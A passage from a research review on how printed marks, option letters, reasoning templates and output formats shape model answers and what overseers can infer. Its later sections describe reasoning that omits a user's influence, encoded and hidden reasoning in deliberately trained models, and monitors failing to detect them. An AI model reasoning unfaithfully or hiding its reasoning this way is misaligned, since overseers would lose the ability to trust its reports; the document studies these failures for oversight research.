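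The model's answer matched the transferred object 98% of the time and the object actually beside the symbol 2% of the time. So transferring the green square's activations also transferred a link to @, which Hasani and colleagues call a "grounding ID". The square's old position can't easily explain the result, because the symbols were in a different order in each image.

The researchers then repeated the swap with four different symbols in the second image and asked about &, which no longer appeared there. The prompt allowed the model to answer "none". When the model had correctly answered "none" before the swap, it named the transferred object 86% of the time afterward. The link therefore depends on which symbol was printed, and the model can use it even when that symbol is missing from the image. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language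 Binding*, had already found that models link an object in an unmarked image to its description in text through a shared identifier. A printed symbol seems to supply an identifier that researchers can choose.

Swapping also worked in two other models, though less consistently. InternVL3.5-8B followed the transferred object 75% of the time for shape and 82% for colour, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B did so 93% of the time for shape and 73% for colour.

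These links may also explain some new errors. If a mark ties an object to one part of the image, objects that cross a boundary should cause more errors. Placing a grid over photographs lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy at saying whether an object was present, from 89.7% to 85.7% on one set of questions. The objects it missed often crossed a grid line or covered several cells.

In the swapping experiment, the question forced the model to use the link, because a model can't say what is in row @ without using the symbol. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same link produces the gain when a model counts triangles and the question never mentions the labels. Hasani and colleagues also swapped activations only between marked images, never from a marked image into a plain one.

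### Does the mark improve the old route or open a new one?

A scaffold might improve a method the model already uses. For instance, a line or label could strengthen the position information from the vision encoder, so that the model mixes up fewer objects. A scaffold might instead let the model solve the problem in another way, such as by reading the printed numbers and keeping a list of them. If the scaffold only strengthens position information, an overseer may see nothing new in the written answer, while a model that relies on labels can write them down, although it doesn't have to.

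The behavioural results suggest that both happen. Shading helped models order shapes by size even though it gave them nothing to read, whereas most of GPT-4o's gain in counting came from the row numbers. Models also seem to handle printed characters better than plain filled squares, so they may rely on reading when they can.

Activation patching between marked and unmarked versions of the same scene could separate the two explanations. Counting triangles would be a suitable task because the question makes sense with or without labels. Researchers would prepare each scene three ways: plain, with a different number beside every shape, and with a meaningless blob in place of each number. The blobs would control for the effect of adding ink near the shapes. The prompt would stay the same, and each number would sit in its own image patches so that researchers could change its activations without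 changing the shape's.

They could then run three tests on scenes where numbers help more than blobs.

| Test | If the marks improve the existing mechanism | If the model uses the printed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy only the position information from the numbered image into the plain one | Most of the gain appears without any numbers | Little of the gain appears |
| In the numbered image, make one triangle's label activations match another's | The total stays the same | The total tends to fall by one |
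| Partly disable the position heads in both images | The gain shrinks | The gain survives, unless reading the labels needs the same heads |

The first test has a simple measure:

share of gain restored = (accuracy after copying − plain accuracy) / (numbered accuracy − plain accuracy)

Copying all of a shape's activations would not work, because Hasani and colleagues' swaps show that those activations can include a link to the label. Researchers would have to copy only the part that lies along position directions found in plain images, as Cui and colleagues did when they strengthened the position signal. The second test would need a control that replaces a label's activations with those of an unused number, to check that the edit doesn't lower the count simply by disrupting the model.

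The third test is the least decisive. A model may need its position heads to tell which shape a printed 7 belongs to, so disabling them could remove the gain under either explanation. Disabling too many could also reduce accuracy to zero both with and without the numbers, which would hide any difference.

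## What do lettered and numbered options do to how a model chooses?

Option letters, like numbers printed on shapes, give a model a short way to refer to things. The model can cite a shape's number at any step of its reasoning because the number identifies part of the problem. An option letter identifies a possible answer, so the model may need it only once, at the end.

Lettered options are convenient for an overseer because the answer is a single token, which a program can score without interpreting prose. An overseer who can see the model's output probabilities can also tell a near tie between "A" and "B" from a confident "A". But companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal these probabilities, as *GYROval* (2026) points out. The probabilities can also disagree with the answer the model then writes. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes earlier work which found that, in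 such cases, reordering the options changes the written answer less than it changes the answer the probabilities favor.

Adding letters to a list of options fits the strict definition of an input scaffold, but adding the options themselves does not quite, because they narrow the answer to one of four and the wrong options may help the model guess which.

### From an answer to its letter

To answer a question with lettered options, a model has to work out which option is right and find its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, showed that these are separate skills. They tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26% right, about chance, when they scored its letters, but 32% when they scored the text of the answers. The 70-billion-parameter version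 got 68% with letters and 65% with text.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the larger model that directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Out of more than 5,000 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The most interesting were "correct letter" heads, including one in layer 40 of 80. These heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. They depend on earlier heads, such as one in layer 24, that attend to the text of the correct option.

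This account held only partly when the labels changed. Lieberum and colleagues simplified the heads by keeping only the three directions in which their queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, varied most on ordinary questions. The simplified heads worked as well as the originals when the labels were A to D. The researchers guessed that these directions encode "the nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the labels. With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly even before its heads were simplified. The heads therefore seem to rely partly on list order and partly on the familiar letters.

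In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues found a similar process in smaller open models. They used questions that required no outside knowledge, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" They moved the correct option to a different letter and patched activations between the two versions. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the choice depended mainly on one attention head in layer 24. A few heads in later layers then raised the chosen letter's logit. The same layers mattered on much harder questions.

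When the researchers relabelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first favoured the letters A to D, which were not in the prompt. Olmo switched abruptly to the new labels in layer 29, and Qwen did so in layer 23. An overseer who read the most likely letter from an earlier layer would have seen one that was not an option.

### Choosing first and finding the letter later

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied when Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B choose an option and when they match it to its letter. They trained linear probes to identify the winning option, then reassigned the letters without moving the options. Just after the model had read the last option, probes on the middle layers could identify the winning option's position but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in late layers, at the tokens just before the answer.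 The models therefore seem to pick an option before they look up its letter.

When Wong and colleagues patched the part of the activations that the probe had used, the effect was negligible at that early point and strong only at the last token before the answer. The early signal may be a by-product of the decision, or only one part of it, so an overseer may not be able to catch the decision that early.

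A second signal, which marked whether each option was correct, did influence the answer. Copying it between two versions of a question restored 38% to 87% of the lost difference in logits when it went to the option with the same letter, but restored almost nothing or increased the loss when it went to the option with the same text. So the letter already plays some role while the model reads the options, and the two steps are less separate than the first result suggests.

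In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found a few "decision heads" in the middle layers of Llama 3, Qwen 3, Olmo 2 and Gemma 3 models. They took factual questions the models had answered correctly and added a passage arguing for a wrong option. When Llama switched to that option, they restored only the attention pattern of one head in layer 17 to what it had been without the passage. This raised the probability of the correct option by an average of 42 percentage points, compared with 47 when they restored the head's whole output.

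A decision head therefore mostly copies whichever option it attends to. Someone monitoring it could see which option the model was about to choose, but not whether evidence or flattery had led to that choice. To find the reason, Sun and colleagues had to trace the choice back to earlier heads that read key words in the persuasive passage.

Copying may also help explain why some labels work better than others. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that, in questions about images, copying heads attended more decisively to one label when the set of labels was one that gave higher accuracy. This is a correlation, so the clearer attention may result from the model's higher confidence in its answer.

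### One question in four orders

A preference for particular letters is called selection bias. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model which type of energy a radiator gives off, and rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter.

| A | B | C | D | Model's answer | Probability of "heat" | Probability of option A |
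|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A, heat | highest of the four | same option |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A, electrical | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| solar | electrical | heat | light | A, solar | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A, light | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The model chose A every time. An overseer who saw only the first order would conclude that it knew the answer, and one who saw only the second would conclude that it didn't. The probabilities suggest that it had some knowledge but also a strong preference for A, since "heat" was always either the most likely answer or the second most likely, with nearly all the remaining probability.

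Averaging over the orders separates the two:

averaged probability of an option = (1 / number of orders) × sum of the probabilities of its letter in each order

Averaging only the three orders in which the model was wrong still puts "heat" first at 0.40, ahead of "light" at 0.23 and "solar" and "electrical" at 0.19 each. The model's preference for A raised a different wrong option in each order, while its knowledge raised "heat" in all three.

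*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) first described selection bias systematically, in 20 models. On MMLU, llama-30B got 53.1% right with the answers in their original order. Its score rose to 68.2% when the right answer was always A and fell to 41.2% when it was always D.

The bias could come from the option's letter or from its position in the list. Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary labels and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out the option, so the letters caused most of the bias in this model. In llama-30B and some other models, a pronounced bias remained without the letters, so position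 mattered too.

### How large the bias is in recent models

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, placing every correct answer at A, then at B, and so on. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between the best and worst placements.

| Model | English, direct answer | English, "step by step" | Chinese, "step by step" | Arabic, "step by step" |
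|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 |

The gaps are mostly smaller than in 2023, and written reasoning usually reduces them further in English. DeepSeek-V3.2 was even less biased in its thinking mode, which produces much longer reasoning. But GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, so testing a model in one language may not show how it behaves in another. The other languages had only about 1,400 questions per placement, so gaps of two or three points there could be noise.

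Examples in the prompt can also add bias, most obviously if the answer to every example is "A". Adding five examples from a standard collection widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

A small gap may also mean only that the questions were easy, since a model will choose an obvious answer under any letter. *Bits or permutations?* cites a test of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable mainly when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. A strong model's low bias on exam questions therefore doesn't show that its bias would stay low on harder questions, where an overseer would most want to know about it.

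### Stable answers that are wrong

Ok and colleagues showed that a single bias score mixes two kinds of behaviour. If every option appears equally often under every letter, then:

unevenness of letters chosen = share of questions whose answer flips × unevenness of letters among those questions

"Unevenness" here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. If a model chooses the same option in all four orders, it picks each letter once, which adds no unevenness. Only questions where the chosen option changes, like the radiator one, can make the shares uneven. Two models can therefore have the same score even if one changes its choice often with a slight preference for A and the other changes rarely but almost always to A.

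Correcting for letter preference can narrow accuracy gaps without preventing many answers from flipping. Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the right answer was under the best letter rather than the worst. Estimating a model's general preference for each letter and dividing it out reduced the gap to 9.6 points, but almost as many answers still flipped when the options were reordered. Combining each order with its reverse reduced the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips.

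Combining option orders raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also added 6.2 points to the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer under every order. So averaging can separate a preference for an option from a preference for a letter, but it doesn't show whether the preferred option is right. An overseer who treated a stable answer as a sign of knowledge would often be misled.

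### Answering without the question

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options but not the question. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% of a set of school science questions right, where guessing would give about 25%.

One question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the right answer, because the other items belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

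Balepur and colleagues read 180 written solutions from three models and found that the models also used less shallow methods: they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements and tried to guess the missing question. When a solution guessed a question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if the answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

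These results don't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that models are much more accurate on complete questions that they can also answer from the options alone. This could mean that they use the same shortcut both times, or just that those questions are easier. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found no sign of the problem in one set of legal questions, and attributes this to the wording of the options rather than the subject. Still, a correct letter doesn't show whether the model knew the answer or inferred it from the options.

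### How much elimination adds to a score

A model that sees the question can still reach the right letter by rejecting the other three. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps by combining all 20 options from five questions about the same passage into one list and asking the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should still find it in the longer list, but one that only finds the question's three wrong options implausible may now prefer an option written for another question.

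They also deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions and let the model reply "none". The table gives percentages for one benchmark of long passages. All models answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Correct, own four options | Correct, 20 shared options | Still chose an option after the right one was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 | 92.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 78.7 | 69.8 |
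| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 69.0 | 99.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 | 56.2 | 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 46.7 | 94.5 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 24. To check whether length alone made the longer list harder, Eltahir and colleagues also tried lists of 20 in which the wrong options came from unrelated passages. Every text model did at least as well on these as with four options, so the drop comes from competition between plausible answers. Calling the whole drop "elimination" is an interpretation, though, because a model with partial knowledge might rank the right answer above three wrong options but not above 19.

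The last column is more worrying for an overseer. Qwen3-32B almost never declined to answer, even when every option was wrong. In ordinary four-option questions, listing "none of these" as a separate option reduced how often it chose a wrong option in these cases from 99% to 52%, but also made it sometimes reject a correct answer that was listed. The format therefore partly determines whether a model appears to recognise that it has no good answer.

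### Accuracy with and without options

Removing only the letters can leave accuracy almost unchanged. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out its chosen option, its selection bias nearly disappeared, while its score went from 67.2% to 66.7% on MMLU and from 84.3% to 84.9% on a set of science questions. Most open models in the same study did worse without letters, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the scoring method, which compared the probabilities the models assigned to each option's text. The letters therefore made GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers easier to score and added a bias, but did not noticeably improve its accuracy.

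Removing the options as well changes the task more. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) had models write free answers, which a second model compared with a reference answer. Several models' rankings changed significantly, and multiple-choice scores agreed poorly with human grading. Free answers remove the clues in the options, but the overseer then has to trust or check the second model's comparison.

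### Inspecting the choice and inspecting the reasoning

Lettered options make a model's choice easier to inspect, but not its reasoning. The letter shows which option the model preferred, and often by how much. In open models, researchers can also find the attention heads that copy the letter. None of this shows why the model preferred that option, and different reasons can lead to the same letter.

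Lettered and numbered options make some tests of a model's reasoning easy to run. An overseer can reorder the options, withhold the question or delete the right answer, then score the results automatically. Each test can rule out a bad reason for choosing the correct letter, such as a bias toward A. To learn the model's actual reason, the overseer still needs the written reasoning or the activations.

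Good written reasoning doesn't guarantee a dependable choice. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine-learning study design and a tampered version. They often picked the original when the two designs were shown in one order but not in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, its explanation still identified the real flaw 92% of the time. A reader who saw only the order it got right would usually find a correct answer with a correct reason, and couldn't tell that swapping the designs would change the model's choice.

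## Do templates and required steps make written reasoning more faithful?

A prompt can prescribe the form of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. It might require numbered steps, a list of subquestions, or separate fields for "reasoning" and "answer". Such a template could make the reasoning tidier, make the answer depend on the written steps, or make the steps report what actually influenced the answer. It could have one of these effects without the others. For example, a model might adopt a user's opinion and then write five neat steps that support it but don't mention its influence. Even if each step follows from the one before, the user's opinion may have biased the first.

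### Three tests on one question

Researchers usually test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by changing the steps, and whether the steps report what influenced the answer by changing the prompt. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses both tests. In one of the paper's examples, which can illustrate both, the question is whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The model writes that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and answers "yes".

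- **Cut the reasoning short.** Keep only the sentence about The Shins and ask for the answer. If the model still says "yes", it didn't need the sentence about Paramore.
- **Insert an error.** Change 1996 to 2006 and let the model continue. The dates now imply "no", so a model that relies on them should change its answer.
- **Add a hint.** Tell the model that the user thinks the answer is "no", and have it reason afresh. If it switches to "no" without mentioning the user's opinion, its reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

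An unchanged answer is hard to interpret in the first two tests. The model may be able to reach the answer without writing any steps, even if the steps it writes are accurate. It may also correct an inserted error, sometimes silently. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates silent correction with a solution that gives 2 + 3 as 23 but uses the correct sum, 5, when comparing it with 6 in the next step.

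*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that change the reasoning. The researchers found that models' answers often stayed the same after they cut the reasoning short or added mistakes. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tests that change the prompt. The models in that study gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them without mentioning the bias.

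Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) cites this figure as an example of a number that looks more objective than it is, because someone has to decide whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young found that the measured rate depended on whether the classifier was a program that searches for set text patterns, that search combined with a language model, or Claude Sonnet 4 acting as a judge.

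It is hard to compare templates by how often models mention hints, because a template with a line for "outside suggestions considered" would probably make models mention hints more often, including hints that had no effect on the answer. A fair test would have to check that mentions increase mainly when the hint changed the answer.

If the written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't show the reasoning was irrelevant to the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used causal mediation analysis to separate the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect that bypasses it. They found that hints can change an answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions them. A hint such as a user's opinion might lead the model to write that Paramore formed in 1994, and that false date might then lead it to answer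 "no". A reader who checked the date would catch the error without knowing what caused it. If the hint bypassed the written reasoning, the dates could be right and the answer still wrong.

Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes argued coherently for "yes" both times. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks in which the reasoning omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Human reviewers and strong language models acting as monitors often did no better than chance on these tasks. The collection focuses on cases where reading the reasoning fails, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

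### Splitting a question into subquestions

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared an ordinary chain of thought with two templates to see whether either template would do better on these tests. In the simpler template, the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text. In the stricter one, which they call factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate call. One call might contain only "When was the band The Shins formed?", without the original question. If a later subquestion needed an earlier answer, the model copied that answer into it. In a final call, the model received the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

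The researchers tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted error (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
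| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Separate calls did best on every faithfulness test in the table but were 4.2 points less accurate than a chain of thought. The model got 79.7% right when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so separate calls kept only about a third of the gain from reasoning.

The one-text template made the model's answers depend more on its written steps, but the steps still left out something that influenced the answers. The template tripled the share of answers that changed after an inserted error, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also made the model more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion, even compared with writing no reasoning, where accuracy fell by 16.6 points. The researchers never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion.

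Separate calls reduced the effect of the suggestion, probably because the suggestion wasn't included in the calls that answered subquestions. This is useful, but it removes an influence instead of making it visible in the written reasoning. The suggestion's remaining effect, a 9-point drop, wasn't visible there either. That drop could have arisen when the model chose the subquestions or when it gave its final answer, since the original question was in its input at both stages.

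In a second hint test, every example in the prompt had the answer "A". This barely affected any of the three methods, so the test could not distinguish between them.

Some of the increase in the inserted-error results may come from the model losing the chance to correct mistakes, rather than from more faithful reasoning. After the researchers inserted an error, the model rewrote the rest of the reasoning. In an ordinary chain of thought, it could look back at the question and earlier steps and might correct the mistake. A separate call that receives a wrong date as part of its subquestion has much less to check it against. Losing that chance could also help explain the lower accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

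A more recent paper, *When Condition Trees Help LLMs Apply Legal Rules*, suggests that separate model calls don't always lower accuracy. It turns each legal rule into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A separate call checks each condition, and a fixed program combines the results. On 2,602 questions, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 87.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.5, but did not improve for GPT-4o mini.

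Here a program computes the final answer from the recorded steps, so a reader can trace a wrong verdict to the condition that the model misjudged. However, the tree supplies legal knowledge as well as structure, so the gain may not come from the separate calls. The design also doesn't show why the model answered "yes" to a particular condition. These accuracy results therefore don't replicate the 2023 faithfulness findings, which come from one model and four sets of questions.

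### A legal template, empty and filled in

An empty template changes only the form of the reasoning, while a partly filled one also provides information. Calais, Santos and colleagues tested both in *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). They gave 17 models questions from the Brazilian bar exam and a standard legal template with fields for the facts, the issue, the rules, their application and the conclusion. They then filled in the fields one at a time with correct content from law professors' explanations and had the model complete the rest. Before the stage that gave the text of the rules, they added one that only named the relevant law.

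The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. From "facts and issue" onwards, each column includes everything to its left.

| Model | No template | Empty template | Facts and issue | Law named | Rules | Application | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 95 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 61 | 61 | 66 | 67 | 88 | 97 | 98 |
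| GPT-4o mini | 63 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| Jurema-7B | 67 | 59 | 63 | 59 | 70 | 87 | 84 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46 | 44 | 50 | 48 | 69 | 77 | 85 |

Ten of the 17 models scored lower with the empty template than without it, five scored the same to the nearest point, and two gained one or two points. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, but Jurema-7B, a model specialised in Brazilian law, lost 8 points.

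The filled-in template helps diagnose errors by showing what a model was missing. Gemma-3-27B gained only one point when the prompt named the applicable law, but 21 points when the prompt included the rules themselves. The model was probably missing the content of the law, since it could usually apply the rules when they were provided. Gemma-3-4B had a more basic problem, often failing to match a stated conclusion to the right option. It still got about one question in six wrong when the prompt included the conclusion.

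Calais and colleagues also looked at whether models kept a correct answer as the information accumulated. Their "stable accuracy" counts a question only if the model gets it right at every stage, starting from the empty template. Some mid-sized models scored up to 30 points lower on this measure than on ordinary accuracy. Random variation would cause part of such a drop. A model with an independent 95% chance of being right at each of the seven stages would be right at all of them only 70% of the time:

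0.95^7 ≈ 0.70

The researchers took a majority vote over three runs to reduce this variation, and some reversals remained.

A second measure counts the stages between the first correct answer and the next wrong one, and treats lower values as more stable. This works for a value of zero, which means no wrong answer followed. But a model that keeps its correct answer for three stages scores 3, and so is rated less stable than a model that loses it after one stage and scores 1. Stable accuracy avoids this problem.

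All these measures use only the final answers, so they can show that a model needed the text of the law, but not whether the "application" field it wrote affected its answer.

### Strict output formats

Software that uses a model's output often needs it in a strict format such as JSON, which stores information in labelled fields. Developers can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format's rules.

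*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that strict formats often lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. One cause was that the model sometimes gave its answer before its reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have contributed to the answer. In one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of words and fill in a "reason" field and an "answer" field. When the researchers turned on its JSON mode, it put the answer first in every response.

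A model produces tokens in order, so when a template puts the reasoning field after the answer field, the reasoning written there can't have influenced the answer, even if the output is tidy. An overseer can spot this from the order of the fields.

The size of the accuracy loss is less certain. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt asked for JSON and 23% when it also specified the fields. But about 60% of its JSON responses to these problems had broken syntax, and repairing such responses raised its scores, so much of that drop may have had nothing to do with reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 75% to 49% with the same change. Almost all its responses were valid JSON, so broken syntax can't explain its loss.

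Tam and colleagues also found that JSON mode improved some classification results, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. With a later OpenAI feature that enforces a specified set of fields, GPT-4o mini scored 3 points lower than with free text on the mathematics problems and 3 points higher on the last-letter task.

In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes tools for structured output, disputed the study's evaluations and its broad conclusion that format constraints significantly affect performance. Later studies support a narrower conclusion. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, but frequently harmed instruction-tuned ones. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) found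 no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. It also found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o.

The most detailed recent test comes from Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*. They measured the difference between a model's score with free text and its score with a required format:

format tax = free-text score − formatted score

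One study compared free text with four formats in six open-weight models, on mathematics, science and logic problems. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of 144 comparisons and rose significantly in only 4. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points. Enforcing the format through constrained decoding lowered it by about another 1.6 points.

Three of the newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, instead scored 1 to 3 points higher when the prompt only asked for a format than when there was no format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics problems when the system forced it to use XML, another format with labelled fields.

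Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single response. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and then the format rules apply.

If a model reasons in free text and reformats its work afterwards, a "reasoning" field in the final output is a rewritten version of that text. Like a provider's summary, it may leave things out, so an overseer would need to keep the free text as well.

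### Checking the tests against known causes

In ordinary use, nobody knows what really caused a model's answer, so it is hard to tell whether a faithfulness test works. One solution is to build models with known faults. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzle. They made one version for each fault:

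- **Reasoning after the fact.** The prompt gave the correct answer, and the model learned to write a solution for it anyway.
- **Encoded reasoning.** The model learned to write its steps in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words.
- **Hidden reasoning.** The model learned to write about an unrelated puzzle and then answer the original one correctly.

The researchers had a test for each fault. They removed the reasoning, paraphrased it, or replaced it with irrelevant reasoning of the same length, then measured how the probability of the original answer changed. For removal, the score is:

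necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

p₁ is the probability of the answer with the reasoning, and p₀ the probability without it. A score near zero means removing the reasoning made little difference.

Each test detected the fault it was meant to find. Removing the reasoning exposed the model that reasoned after the fact, paraphrasing exposed the encoded reasoning, and irrelevant text exposed the hidden reasoning. These signals appeared at different points in training, and the one for encoded reasoning sometimes faded later, so checking only once could miss it.

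The necessity score is less informative when a model is confident. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. If it lowers the probability only from 99% to 90%, the score is still 0.83, although the model would almost certainly have given the same answer.

The artificial faults were also unusually easy to detect. For example, the model that reasoned after the fact still had the correct answer in its prompt when the researchers removed its reasoning. A model that only leans towards an answer before writing would be harder to catch. Liu and colleagues also stress that passing all three tests doesn't show that reasoning is faithful. None of the tests directly checks whether the text mentions a user's suggestion.

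Editing what a model knows is another way to get a known cause. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava used such edits to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, for tasks including fact-checking, analogies and counting objects. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher.

Some faithfulness metrics fail when researchers check them against outside evidence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models that had already been ranked for faithfulness by how they acknowledged influences on their answers. The models' scores differed significantly on every metric, but a metric that works by blocking attention put them in the wrong order. A significant difference therefore doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness. The original ranking is also open to doubt, because a model can fail to mention a hint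 that influenced its answer and still depend on its written steps.

Faithfulness metrics can also be checked against human labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) did this and found that detection failed when the models' answers were wrong, which is when an overseer would most need it. The study also found that the benchmark's documentation and data were inconsistent about what its four label codes meant. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) questions whether people can provide such labels, because they can't see the computation that the text is supposed to reflect. Readers may also mistake a correct answer for a faithful explanation, and *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) finds that existing evaluations often confuse correctness with faithfulness.

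Metrics can also disagree because they measure different things. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues erase the information in a step from the model's weights and check whether its prediction changes. Suppose a model knows that Paramore formed in 2004 and writes this down, but doesn't use the written sentence to reach its answer. Changing the sentence would not change the answer, but erasing the knowledge might. If it did, the step would be faithful to what the model knows, even though the answer did not depend on the text.

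*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines whether training a model to do better on one faithfulness metric also improves its scores on others. It concludes that the metrics capture distinct aspects of faithfulness, so researchers should report several of them.

### Which early conclusions hold up

There is good evidence that a suggestion can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Both the changed answer and the missing mention are visible in the output, although the exact rate at which this happens depends on who or what classifies the text. This doesn't show that the reasoning had no role in producing the answer.

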